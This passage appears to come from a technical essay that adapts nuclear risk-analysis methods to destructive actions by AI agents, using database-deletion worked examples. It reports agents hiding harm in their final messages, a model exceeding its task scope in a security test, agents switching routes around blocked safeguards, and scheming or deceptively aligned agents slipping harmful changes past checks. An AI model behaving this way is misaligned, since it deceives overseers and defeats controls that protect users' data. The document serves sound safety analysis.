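The count should come from a program that inspects the database after each run. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) similarly uses a fixed check to record whether an agent in software operations hit the wrong target or used a broader command than it needed. An agent's own report is a poor substitute. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

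### Ranking the safeguards

Jackson and colleagues point out that descriptions of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are hard to use for prioritizing precautions. A fault tree makes this easier, because an analyst can remove one safeguard at a time and see how much the result rises. Nuclear analysts call the ratio of the new result to the original the risk achievement worth. NRC distinguishes it from the risk reduction worth, which measures how much the risk would fall if a feature were perfect and helps in choosing improvements. Risk reduction worth cannot rank the five events here, because they form a single cut set, and making any one of them impossible reduces the result to zero.

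| Safeguard removed | Rise with separate credentials | Rise with a shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| Online backup | 50-fold | 2-fold |
| Separate credentials | 25-fold | already absent |
| Offline copy | 20-fold | 20-fold |
| Approval step | 10-fold | 10-fold |

The online backup is the most valuable safeguard when it has its own credential. When one credential can delete both the database and the online backup, the backup becomes the least valuable safeguard. It gives very little protection from this kind of accident, though it still helps if a disk fails. The offline copy then matters most, and without it the company would lose its data about once in eight years.

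Multiplying these ratios does not always give the combined effect of removing two safeguards. Removing both the approval step and the offline copy raises the result 200-fold, because the model treats their failures as independent. Removing both the online backup and the separate credentials raises it only 50-fold, because the credentials protect nothing once the backup is gone. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's safeguards with a similar ratio, the probability of catastrophe without a safeguard divided by the probability with it. They also warn that analysts must model overlapping safeguards jointly.

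The approval step may be less reliable than its place in the table suggests. Wang and colleagues tested confirmation by a simulated user, and none of the five models caused harm in 135 sessions in total. But the simulated user approved only what the task had asked for and, unlike a person, could not tire of reading requests. Confirmation also reduced the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna completed, from 40% without any defence to 26%.

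A real approver may share the agent's mistake. Wang and colleagues reran 208 harmful sessions from the harmful step. In 63 of them, the harm fell by at least half when they removed the task's request for that step or its pressure to get the work done. Someone who has asked an agent to reset "the test database" will probably approve the reset, even if the address belongs to production. The 0.10 therefore has to be the approver's failure rate under the triggering condition, not over all requests. If it were 0.5, a company with a shared credential would lose its data about once in 32 years instead of once in 160.

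The ranking also depends on the inputs. The offline copy ranks above the approval step only because its invented failure probability is half as large. If the copy were untested and that probability were set to 1, it would rank last. Nuclear plants do not rely on such a ranking alone. NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* says that an expert panel grades plant equipment through an integrated decision, partly because different importance measures give different insights.

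### Decisions the numbers can inform

Murray and colleagues describe deciding whether to deploy a system or reduce its risk first by comparing its estimated risk with a tolerance set in advance. Suppose the company will accept one permanent loss in 1,000 years, or 0.001 per year. With a shared credential, the estimated loss rate is above this limit even at the 5th percentile of the deletion rate (0.0014 per year), while with separate credentials it is below the limit even at the 95th (0.00055 per year). The company can therefore decide to separate the credentials without first measuring the deletion rate more precisely.

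The company needs some evidence that separating the credentials works. At the mean deletion rate, separate credentials meet the tolerance if the agent goes on to delete the backup in less than about 8% of cases. If the company ran about 25 varied trials starting just after the database was deleted, and the agent left the backup alone in all of them, the 95th percentile of the estimated probability that it deletes the backup would be below that limit.

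With a shared credential, the company would need a deletion rate 25 times lower, about 0.00025, to reach the same frequency. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, it would need about 2,000 trials without a deletion to get an estimate that low, which is much more work than creating a second credential.

The same tolerance is a reason for the company to keep its other safeguards. Even with separate credentials, dropping the offline copy would raise the frequency to 0.005 per year, and dropping the approval step instead would raise it to 0.0025 per year.

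The estimate that the company will lose its data only once in 4,000 years is not a reliable prediction, because the model leaves out several causes of loss. It excludes the 98% of tasks without the triggering condition. If the agent tried to delete the live database in one in 10,000 of those tasks, a rate too low for 400 trials to detect, it would make about two attempts a year in addition to the 2.5 in the model. The model also excludes attackers, failed disks and careless administrators. Karim and colleagues advise reading their own risk scores as comparisons, not as absolute losses. The same applies to these results, so an insurer should not use them to set a premium.

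These figures also do not cover an agent that deletes the backup on purpose. The 0.02 for separate credentials applies to an agent that is confused about which system it is working on and has no particular reason to look for another way in.

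## When the agent chooses the harmful action

An agent with a goal may try another tool or credential when an access rule blocks the first. Fire damage to cables does not depend on which valve matters, and protecting one cable does not cause the fire to damage another instead.

When an agent chooses the harmful action, the probability that a safeguard fails depends on how often the agent tries, so testing the safeguard alone cannot determine it. The fault tree also treats its cut sets as random accidents, but a persistent agent tends to end up completing whichever cut set is easiest.

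### Three routes to one database

Suppose three routes lead to the same database, and access controls block each one with probability 0.9.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tries one route at random and gives up if blocked | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Tries the routes in turn until one works | 1 − 0.9³ | 0.27 |
| Does the same with ten routes | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ | 0.65 |
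| Tries three routes, but each blocked attempt has a 50% chance of ending the run | 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.45² × 0.1 | 0.17 |

The first row shows the result when an analyst measures how often one access control fails and enters that figure in the tree. The other rows assume that the controls fail independently. If one rule governs all three routes, they are either all open or all blocked, so trying another route does not improve the agent's chance of success.

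Based on the last row, a possible remedy is to end every run at the first refusal. This would return the probability to 0.10 and make the simple model correct again. But it works only if the agent has to try a route to find out whether it is open. An agent that can read its permissions first will go straight to the open route, leaving no refused attempt to detect.

Closing a route can also achieve much less than the tree predicts. Suppose an agent causes harm in 50 of 100 test runs, 45 times through a storage tool and 5 times through a deployment script. A tree with a separate event for each route predicts that closing the storage tool will leave 5 harmful runs. But if the agent switches to the script whenever the storage tool blocks it, all 50 runs will still be harmful. The ranking of safeguards in the worked example therefore holds only for an agent that does not adapt.

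Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes failure as a load that exceeds a system's capacity. A persistent agent can shift the load to wherever capacity is lowest, whereas strengthening one wall of a house does not make an earthquake shake it harder.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a security challenge, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had given the model the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. Unlike most incident collections, this one includes the total number of runs, so it can be used to estimate a rate. Updating the Jeffreys prior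 with these counts gives Beta(9.5, 34.5), with a mean of 0.22 and a 90% interval from about 0.12 to 0.32. This estimate comes from one unusual test setup, and it measures how often the model left its task, not how often it tries a second route after a refusal.

### Wrong actions that look right

Nuclear analysts already have to model the plant's operators, who, unlike its equipment, act for reasons. When an operator does something harmful, as opposed to failing to act, analysts call it an error of commission.

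The best-known case is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a lamp in the control room showed only that a signal to close it had been sent. Coolant escaped while an instrument reading made it look as if the reactor system had too much water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were keeping the core covered. This was sensible given their training and what they could see, but part of the core melted.

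Errors of commission are hard to list because a person could do so many wrong things. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for finding them is A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), whose main guidelines date from 2000. Its premise is that trained people seldom make a serious error unless the situation leads them to it. Analysts therefore search for an "error-forcing context", a combination of plant conditions and human factors, such as training or a misleading display, that makes the wrong action look right.

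They begin with the accident as the crew expects it to unfold. Then they look for deviations, in which the plant behaves differently but still resembles the expected accident. For each deviation they ask which written rule would now give bad advice, which failed instrument would hide the difference, and which habits would push the crew the wrong way. They also consider what might later alert the crew to the mistake. The probability of the wrong action is a sum over the contexts they find:

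P(wrong action) = Σ P(context) × P(wrong action, given the context)

Experts usually estimate the second factor. ATHEANA's 2007 user's guide gives them a few reference points, from 0.5 for a crew likely to fail down to 0.001 for one extremely unlikely to fail. The analyst then allows for the chance that the crew recovers in time.

Later methods changed the search or the scoring. In Commission Errors Search and Assessment (CESA), from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, analysts start with actions that the procedures call for in some accidents and look for situations where the same actions would be harmful. This shortens the search considerably. The Commission's newer Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) divides a task into mental functions, such as detecting a signal, understanding it and deciding what to do. Analysts estimate a failure probability for each function and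 adjust it for factors such as unfamiliar situations and unreliable information.

ATHEANA's formula fits an agent well. Suppose an agent cleans up old databases. In 97% of tasks nothing is misleading, and the agent deletes live data with probability 0.0001. In 2% the live database has a name like a test copy's, which raises the probability to 0.1. In the remaining 1% the live database also looks idle, because a backup server has taken over its traffic, and the probability is 0.5.

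0.97 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0071

The misleading contexts make up 3% of the tasks and account for almost 99% of the deletions. A test that used only typical tasks would miss nearly all of the risk.

An analyst can also measure the second factor better for an agent than for a crew, because a developer can put an agent through the same accident 500 times without its remembering earlier runs, as human operators would. Finding the contexts and estimating how often they occur is then the harder part.

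These methods assume that the operator wants the plant to be safe, so better information would correct the error. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that has confused two databases, but much weaker for one that knows it is exceeding its instructions. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, evidence that the system was real had little effect on whether the model went ahead.

To model knowing overreach, analysts can adapt ATHEANA's search to find contexts in which breaking a rule helps the agent finish its task, such as a blocked tool or an impossible request. Experimenters should then test the agent in these contexts with the real safeguards on, and count the runs that end in harm by any route.

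### The dispute over terrorism

Touzet and colleagues use the term "threat modelling" for risk models whose pathways usually include an adversary who intends harm. Risk analysts argued for years about whether PRA can model such an adversary.

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security produced a bioterrorism assessment that followed an attack through a long event tree. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices, such as which pathogen to use, as if those choices were chance events. In a 2008 review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, the National Research Council of the US National Academies objected that terrorists choose in response to the defences they see. It wanted the department to model their choices as decisions.

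In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues argued that no single method is likely to be enough for a problem as new as terrorism risk, and that event trees remain useful alongside models of the adversary's decisions. A probability can express a defender's belief about what an adversary will choose. Paté-Cornell points out more generally that Bayesian probabilities do not need statistics and can describe events that have never happened.

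In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) objected that attackers can research their options before acting and may know things the defender does not. Even perfectly calibrated experts would then give the wrong probabilities, because the attacker's choice depends on different information. Brown and Cox recommended defences that hold up across a range of possible attacker beliefs.

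Brown and Cox are right about this, and it matters for agents. An analyst may correctly give each of ten stored credentials a 10% chance of still working, but an agent that can check them all before using one has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works.

A compromise is to keep the tree but turn the adversary's chance nodes into decision nodes, as Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) did for bioterrorism in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*. Suppose the safeguards on three routes to a database have failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5. If the agent chooses a route at random, the average probability of failure is 0.17. If it chooses the weakest route, the probability is 0.5. Fixing that route would lower the probability to 0.01, while improving only the other two would leave it at 0.5.

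A decision node overstates the risk if the agent does not know which route is weakest. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks, 2009) deals with this by putting probability distributions on what the adversary wants and believes, then simulating its choice. For an agent, those distributions would mostly be guesses. The worst case is an easier assumption to justify. The company also decides which routes exist, an advantage that counterterrorism officials lack.

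Unlike terrorists, most agents that overreach are trying to finish a task, and the damage is a by-product. They have no reason to search for the most destructive option. Treating every agent as an adversary would therefore exaggerate the risk. It could also lead a company to neglect ordinary confusion about folder names, which probably causes more of the losses today.

### A risk budget for mistakes and scheming

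A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sketches one for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work near people. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products.

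The budget has three parts:

| Cause of the harm | Share of the budget | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to another safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to another safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed, with most evidence still to be gathered |

Scheming here means intentionally and covertly pursuing an objective that conflicts with the company's intentions. The shares add up only if each harm is counted under exactly one cause. Barrett and colleagues assign a harm with several causes to the dominant one, but acknowledge they have not tested this rule on mixed cases. The PocketOS incident combined a mistake with an unauthorised deletion, and it would be hard to say which was dominant.

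The numbers are targets, and Barrett and colleagues note in their list of weaknesses that nobody derived the 1 in 10,000. Scheming could do harm through the robots' code or through the company's other systems, but further down, the draft assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to the code, which leaves nothing for the other systems.

The case usefully specifies what an adversarial agent could do, rather than estimating how likely the agent is to be adversarial. It assumes the agent codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the full review process and can spread a harmful change over many submissions, but cannot alter the systems that check its work. The company then has to show what proportion of planted harmful changes its checks catch without raising so many false alarms that developers cannot work.

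If physical limits on the robots fail to prevent harm one time in 100 (an invented figure), independently of the code checks, a budget of 1 in 40,000 allows the checks to miss 0.25% of harmful changes. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, the company would have to catch about 770 planted changes in a row to bring the 95th percentile of the miss rate down to that level.

Even this would not be enough if the agent could keep trying. With 100 independent attempts in three months, there is a 22% chance that at least one would get past the checks. Barrett and colleagues address this by suspending the agent after a confirmed detection and withdrawing the code it has contributed since the last verified version. This brings the risk close to that of a single attempt, provided that the company recognises a planted change as deliberate and doesn't treat each one as an ordinary bug, which would let the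 agent make all 100 attempts.

The case also requires that the checks share no failure mode. After any change to the model, its surrounding software or its permissions, the agent may only propose changes until the company has repeated the tests. Both conditions are sound for any of the models in the earlier sections. The case does not yet support deployment, and Barrett and colleagues changed the question it addresses to whether RobotCorp should fund more work on the controls.

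### A bowtie model of losing control

A bowtie diagram has a fault tree on the left, an unwanted event in the middle and an event tree on the right. In one such model, posted in June 2026, the unwanted event is human loss of control over advanced AI. The model's estimate of the probability that this happens by 2070 is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

The model takes six threats, multiplies the base probability of each by the failure probabilities of two or three barriers, and adds the products. One threat is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' aims. At the most likely values, it contributes

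0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027

The inputs come from books, surveys, policy reports and online discussions. According to the notes, the modeller inferred the ranges for many of the barriers because no source states them. The estimate that containment fails 50 to 70% of the time relies on accounts of a role-playing game in which one person, acting as the AI, persuades another to let it out. The result agrees with published expert estimates, but this is weak evidence for it because many of the inputs came from the same experts.

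The interval is artificially narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so high and low values largely cancel. When the modeller moved just the six base probabilities together from the bottom of their ranges to the top, the result rose from 8.2% to 17.9%.

Assuming that barriers fail independently is even more questionable for deceptive alignment, where an AI system deceives the people who run the barriers. If a system that defeated the strongest barrier in each path always defeated the others too, deceptive alignment would contribute 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, and the total for all six threats would be about 38%. The model also gives an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 once control is lost. That figure already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control, so it is much lower than the severity the model's inputs imply.

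The diagram is a reasonable way to organise a discussion of which barriers exist. Its percentages should not go into any other calculation.

### How far evidence about intentions reaches

A company could try to avoid using adversary models by showing that its agent has no hidden aims. The most detailed public attempt is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, among others. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

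Four lines of evidence support the second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, an examination of how these particular models were trained, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic concludes from the experiments and the examination of training only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". If it did exist, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

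These four phrases address one question and may share a flaw, so a risk analyst cannot turn them into numbers and multiply them as if they were independent. For example, a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could weaken both the alignment assessment and the record of earlier models as evidence. Anthropic lists this awareness of being tested as a limitation in its report, along with the possibility that abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

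Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

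The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An argument that an agent is too limited to cause severe harm can be sound, but it may stop holding as the agent becomes more capable. Similarly, the rule that a poor electrical contact can light a panel lamp but cannot move a valve stops holding when the current increases. Barrett and colleagues found a further problem when they tried to reuse a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was not capable enough at scheming to cause severe harm. The argument depended on oversight inside Google, which a customer who buys the model does not get. Barrett and colleagues expect arguments from limited ability to stop working for the most capable models.

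Searching old records helps only with harm that leaves a visible trace. After its security-test incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence about break-ins through the internet, but it provides little information about what a model would do in situations it has not yet encountered.

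Evidence of this kind can justify deploying a model with limited abilities, but it cannot give the probability that a particular agent is concealing something, which a fault tree would need. It is better to assume concealment where the possible harm is severe, and to test whether the safeguards work.

### Choosing a method

The three classes of destructive action call for different methods.

| Class of action | Method | What goes into the model |
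|---|---|---|
| Mistaken execution | Circuit-fault model, with an ATHEANA-style search for misleading contexts | The rate of the harmful command in each context, multiplied by the safeguards' failure probabilities in that context |
| Knowing overreach | Trials of whole runs, with the real safeguards on and several routes available | The share of runs that end in harm by any route |
| Concealed action | Adversary model with stated abilities | A probability of 1 that the agent tries, and credit only for safeguards that withstand the stated adversary |

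The analyst can test which method suits an agent by closing one route to harm in a disposable copy of the system and repeating the trials. If harm falls by about as much as the fault tree predicts, the circuit-fault model is adequate for that agent and task. If harm moves to another route, the analyst should use whole-run trials. The analyst should use the adversary model if there is evidence that the agent hides its actions, or if the harm would be so severe that the company could not accept being wrong about the agent's intentions.

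Where an action fits two classes, the more cautious method should apply, whichever cause seems dominant. PocketOS would therefore need whole-run trials.

Assuming that the agent acts deliberately can change the company's decision. In the worked example, separate credentials kept the estimated frequency of data loss within the company's tolerance of once in 1,000 years. If the company assumes one deliberate attempt a year, and has no evidence that the credentials or the approval step would stop it, it can rely only on the offline copy. Staff fail to restore that copy 5% of the time, so the estimated frequency of data loss rises to once in 20 years. The company would then need to keep more copies that the agent cannot reach or withdraw the agent's access to the live database.

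## Checking the model against experience

A fire PRA predicts how often fires at a plant will damage the reactor core. Nobody can check that prediction by counting accidents, because no fire has yet caused core damage. *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*, by Siu, Coyne and two other NRC researchers, instead compares the predictions with close calls and less serious events.

### Fire PRAs against the record

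The close calls were nine US events from 1969 to 2004 and a 2010 fire at the Robinson plant. Analysts had estimated the probability that each one would have gone on to damage the core. Adding these probabilities gives a fractional number of accidents. Browns Ferry counts as 0.20 of an accident (other estimates run from 0.03 to 0.40), and the remaining nine events together as about 0.001.

The comparison therefore depends on whether Browns Ferry is included in the data. Experience suggests slightly more core damage than the fire PRAs predict if it is included, and much less if it is left out. Siu and colleagues thought that leaving it out was probably closer to the truth, because US plants had changed so much since 1975, but they were uneasy about discarding evidence. One lesson of that fire was to use water promptly on electrical fires, yet reluctance to use water still delayed firefighters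 in 1995. Siu and colleagues concluded that fire PRAs may overstate the risk, but they could not establish by how much.

Less serious events are common enough to compare directly. The table shows the rates from three plant models next to the US average for 1980 to 2012.

| Event caused by fire | Predicted, per reactor per year | Observed, per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor shuts down | 0.06 to 0.30 | 0.03 |
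| Plant loses outside power | 0.008 to 0.015 | 0.002 |

These predictions of shutdowns are clearly too high, but the predictions of core damage may still be about right, because analysts refine the scenarios that contribute most to core damage and leave rough, cautious estimates in the rest.

The models were more accurate about which fires matter. Most of their important scenarios, such as electrical fires near a concentration of vital cables, resemble real events. The main exception was fires in the yard outside the buildings, where the large transformers stand. These ranked first or second in all three models, but none of about 50 yard fires reported from 1985 to 2012 came close to a serious accident. The models also left out some features of real events. For example, they treat fire only as the start of a scenario, but at Robinson the first event caused a second fire.

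### Cost and stacked assumptions

*Developing a New Fire PRA Framework by Integrating Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Sakurahara, Reihani and colleagues, 2014) lists complaints about plants' switch to risk-based fire protection: unexpectedly high costs, a shortage of people who could model fires, and overly cautious assumptions. It notes that the standard NRC and EPRI procedure called its own figures for spurious operations generally conservative, by an unknown amount. *Integrated Fire Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Modeling in Support of Operational Efficiency* (Kaspar, Ratté and colleagues, 2022) still lists circuit failures among five areas where fire PRAs could be more realistic. In one important scenario, a more detailed simulation of the fire and the crew fighting it halved the estimated frequency of core damage, though some of the researchers had developed that simulation.

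Each cautious assumption may be defensible, but the overestimates multiply along a chain of probabilities. If five factors are each 1.6 times too high, the result is about ten times too high. *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models* (Saunders and Burns, 2014) reports the effect of replacing one group of assumptions at a time at three US plants. Newer figures for how often circuits misoperate, and for how long, cut the estimated frequency of core damage by 22 to 41%. Assuming smaller fires in electrical cabinets cut it by 34 to 72%. All the changes together cut it by up to about a factor of ten.

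A factor of ten is probably too large. Saunders and Burns were industry consultants, and they made some optimistic replacements. They assumed that operators make no more errors in a fire than in other emergencies, and they removed every scenario in which smoke or heat drives operators out of the control room. Siu and colleagues also object that the lower fire frequencies relied on a downward trend that later data disproved.

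*Using Fire Event Experience Beyond Fire Ignition Frequencies* (Lindeman and Melly, 2026) describes how NRC and EPRI have since replaced several assumptions with details from records of real fires. Only 18% of 280 fires at operating reactors shut the reactor down, though fire PRAs had assumed that every fire would. That assumption alone could explain why the three models predicted too many shutdowns. The older models also treated an oil fire as a large burning pool, but a review of about 160 events showed that most were burning sprays. A large pool would burn out in about a minute, whereas crews took about 11 minutes on average to put out real oil fires.

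The new model for high-energy electrical arcs, which can make equipment explode, raises the estimated risk at some plants and lowers it at others.

### How a cautious model can mislead

At one of the plants that Saunders and Burns studied, a single scenario involving temporarily stored material rose from about 5% of the fire risk to about 40% when they removed the cautious assumptions. This could happen without any change in the scenario's frequency if the total risk fell eightfold because the original model had overestimated the other scenarios. A manager who relied on the original ranking would have spent money in the wrong places.

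The same thing can happen when analysts compare fire with other hazards at a plant. In applications covering 20 reactors, fire made up about 70% of the estimated core damage frequency on average. If the fire estimates were five times too high and the others were accurate, fire's true share would be about 32%.

Cautious assumptions can also make a good design look no better than a bad one. In the worked example of the deleted database, separate credentials cut the estimated frequency of permanent loss from 0.0062 to 0.00025 per year. An analyst who assumes that the agent always deletes the backup as well gets 0.0125 per year with or without separate credentials.

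For the same reason, removing a safeguard can look harmless. If a model already assumes that a fire has disabled a pump, taking the pump out of service adds nothing to the estimated risk. Saunders and Burns warn that this could distort decisions about how long a plant may run with equipment out of service.

Cautious values are still good for showing that a risk is acceptable, but to rank safeguards or compare designs, an analyst needs best estimates.

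### Learning from near misses

An accident precursor is an event that goes part of the way towards a serious accident. In 1978 a review committee urged the NRC to analyse such events, and the agency set up a programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim was to estimate the risk from all US plants together, not from each plant separately.

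The analyst starts with the plant's risk model, marks whatever failed in the event as failed, and leaves everything else at its usual failure probability. The model then gives the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, the analyst calculates how much the probability of core damage rose while it was out of action. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the basic threshold for a precursor at one in a million and the threshold for a significant event at one in 1,000.

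*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports that in 2024 the programme screened 165 event reports, analysed 24 of the events and found nine precursors, plus a tenth for which the plant had issued no event report. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors would have been a poor measure of risk. One event that did not qualify as a precursor was a spurious operation without a fire. At the Hatch plant, electronic noise from a failed circuit card closed a steam valve and disabled an emergency cooling system for about four hours. The analysts judged this too short to matter.

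A company could score its agents' near misses in the same way. The table uses the invented values from the worked example, with separate credentials.

| Near miss | Calculation | Probability of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| The approval step stops the deletion | 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| The agent deletes the live database but not the backup | 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Staff find that the offline copy has been unreadable for three months | (0.005 − 0.00025) × 0.25 | 0.0012 |

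The unreadable copy scores slightly higher than the deletion, even though no customer would have noticed it.

These scores rely on the risk model for the probabilities of everything that did not fail, so they are not independent evidence. Adding them up can also overstate the risk. In an average year, the worked example predicts about 2.25 blocked attempts and 0.25 completed deletions of the live database. Their scores add up to 0.00048, almost twice the model's 0.00025 for permanent loss. The sum is too high because the score for each blocked attempt already includes the chance of an attempt getting through, and the sum then counts the attempts that do get through as well.

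### A test an operator can run

The worked example predicts that the company will lose its live database 0.25 times a year, whether or not it can restore the data. Suppose this happens twice in one year. If the deletions are independent and the prediction is right, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives

P(two or more) = 1 − e^(−0.25) × (1 + 0.25) = 0.026

Allowing for the uncertainty in the tested deletion rate raises this only to about 0.033. The company should therefore review its inputs, although the result doesn't prove them wrong, since about one company in 40 with an accurate model would see the same result. It should also set the counting period in advance and count two deletions as one if they have the same cause, such as a faulty script that ran twice.

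A year without a deletion is much less informative, because it has a 78% chance under the model. The probability of seeing no deletions falls to 5% only after 12 years. Counting deletions therefore reveals a model that underestimates the risk much sooner than one that overestimates it.

Earlier steps in the chain happen more often than later ones and help show which input is wrong. The model predicts 400 tasks a year under the triggering condition and about 2.5 attempts to delete the live database. Under the model, the probability of eight or more attempts in a year is about 0.4%. If the logs show eight, either the agent is more dangerous than the tests suggested or the condition is more common than assumed. If they show only three attempts but two got past the approval step, the company should check the probability of 0.10 used for that step.

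### Validating AI risk models

Companies can count deletions because agents already delete things. Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper deals with catastrophes such as large AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but there is no record of the worst outcomes in these AI risk models. Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence if companies documented them well. Workshop participants complained that developers highlight successes over failures and that sources disagree about how much damage an incident did.

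Nobody can show that a risk model is accurate without outcomes to compare it with, but the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. The workshop did not resolve this problem, though it produced some partial substitutes for the comparison.

One substitute for checking the model against experience is sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst varies each input and measures how much the result changes. If a large change in an input hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters less. Another is to calculate Shapley values, which divide a result among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the analyst could add them. If the inputs rank the same in importance when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent.

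Neither check can show that the model is right. For example, if every probability in a simple chain is three times too low, the order of importance is still the same.

Partial validation is stronger because it compares part of the model with reality. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers. Analysts would compare the trial results with the risk model's estimate before using them as inputs, because an estimate cannot be tested against the data used to set it.

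Inputs are easier to test in a model of destructive actions. A company could slip 50 fake deletion requests, which can't delete anything, into the approval queue. If the approval step lets through 10% of such requests, as the model assumes, about five should pass, and there is only a 2.5% chance that ten or more will. Practising restoring the offline copy can test another input.

Better reporting of near misses would help both kinds of model. Workshop participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which offers an independent channel because airlines were reluctant to share information directly with their regulator. A similar channel for AI could collect reports of blocked deletions and unreadable backups, which companies have little reason to publish.

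### Signs that the model is failing

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An incident matches none of the listed scenarios | The list is incomplete and the total is too low | Add the scenario and search for similar ones before recalculating |
| One elicited number decides the result | The result is mostly an opinion | Measure that number, or choose a design that does not depend on it |
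| The estimates are older than the deployed AI model | The tests measured a different system | Repeat the tests and give the old results less weight |
| Counts differ sharply from predictions | At least one input or assumption is wrong | Compare each step of the chain with the logs |
| A top-ranked scenario never produces a close call | Cautious assumptions may have inflated it | Replace them with best estimates and rank the scenarios again |

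Incidents that were not on the list also give a rough idea of how much it is missing. If two of a company's eight incidents were unlisted, the list covers about three-quarters of incidents. Until the company has repaired the list, it could raise the predicted number of incidents by a third. This would not account for severity, and unlisted incidents may also be more severe. US reactors are in a better position. Hunter reports that the precursor programme has found no new ways for components to fail.

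An analyst can test whether the decision depends on a single estimate by varying that estimate across the experts' range. In the worked example, separate credentials meet the company's tolerance only if the agent goes on to delete the backup in less than about 8% of cases. If one expert estimates 2% and another 15%, the company should run the trials rather than base its decision on the average.

Old estimates are the easiest sign to detect if someone has recorded what each one applies to. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook based on more than 900 precursors, tells analysts to make sure a model represents the plant as built and as operated. For an agent, that means the current AI model, tools, permissions and safeguards. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally preferred to update a risk model when the evidence changes, not only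 on fixed dates. A new kind of attack, a failed assumption or the release of a more capable AI model could prompt an update. If the company records which AI model version and permissions each probability applies to, an engineer who changes either can see which probabilities to measure again.
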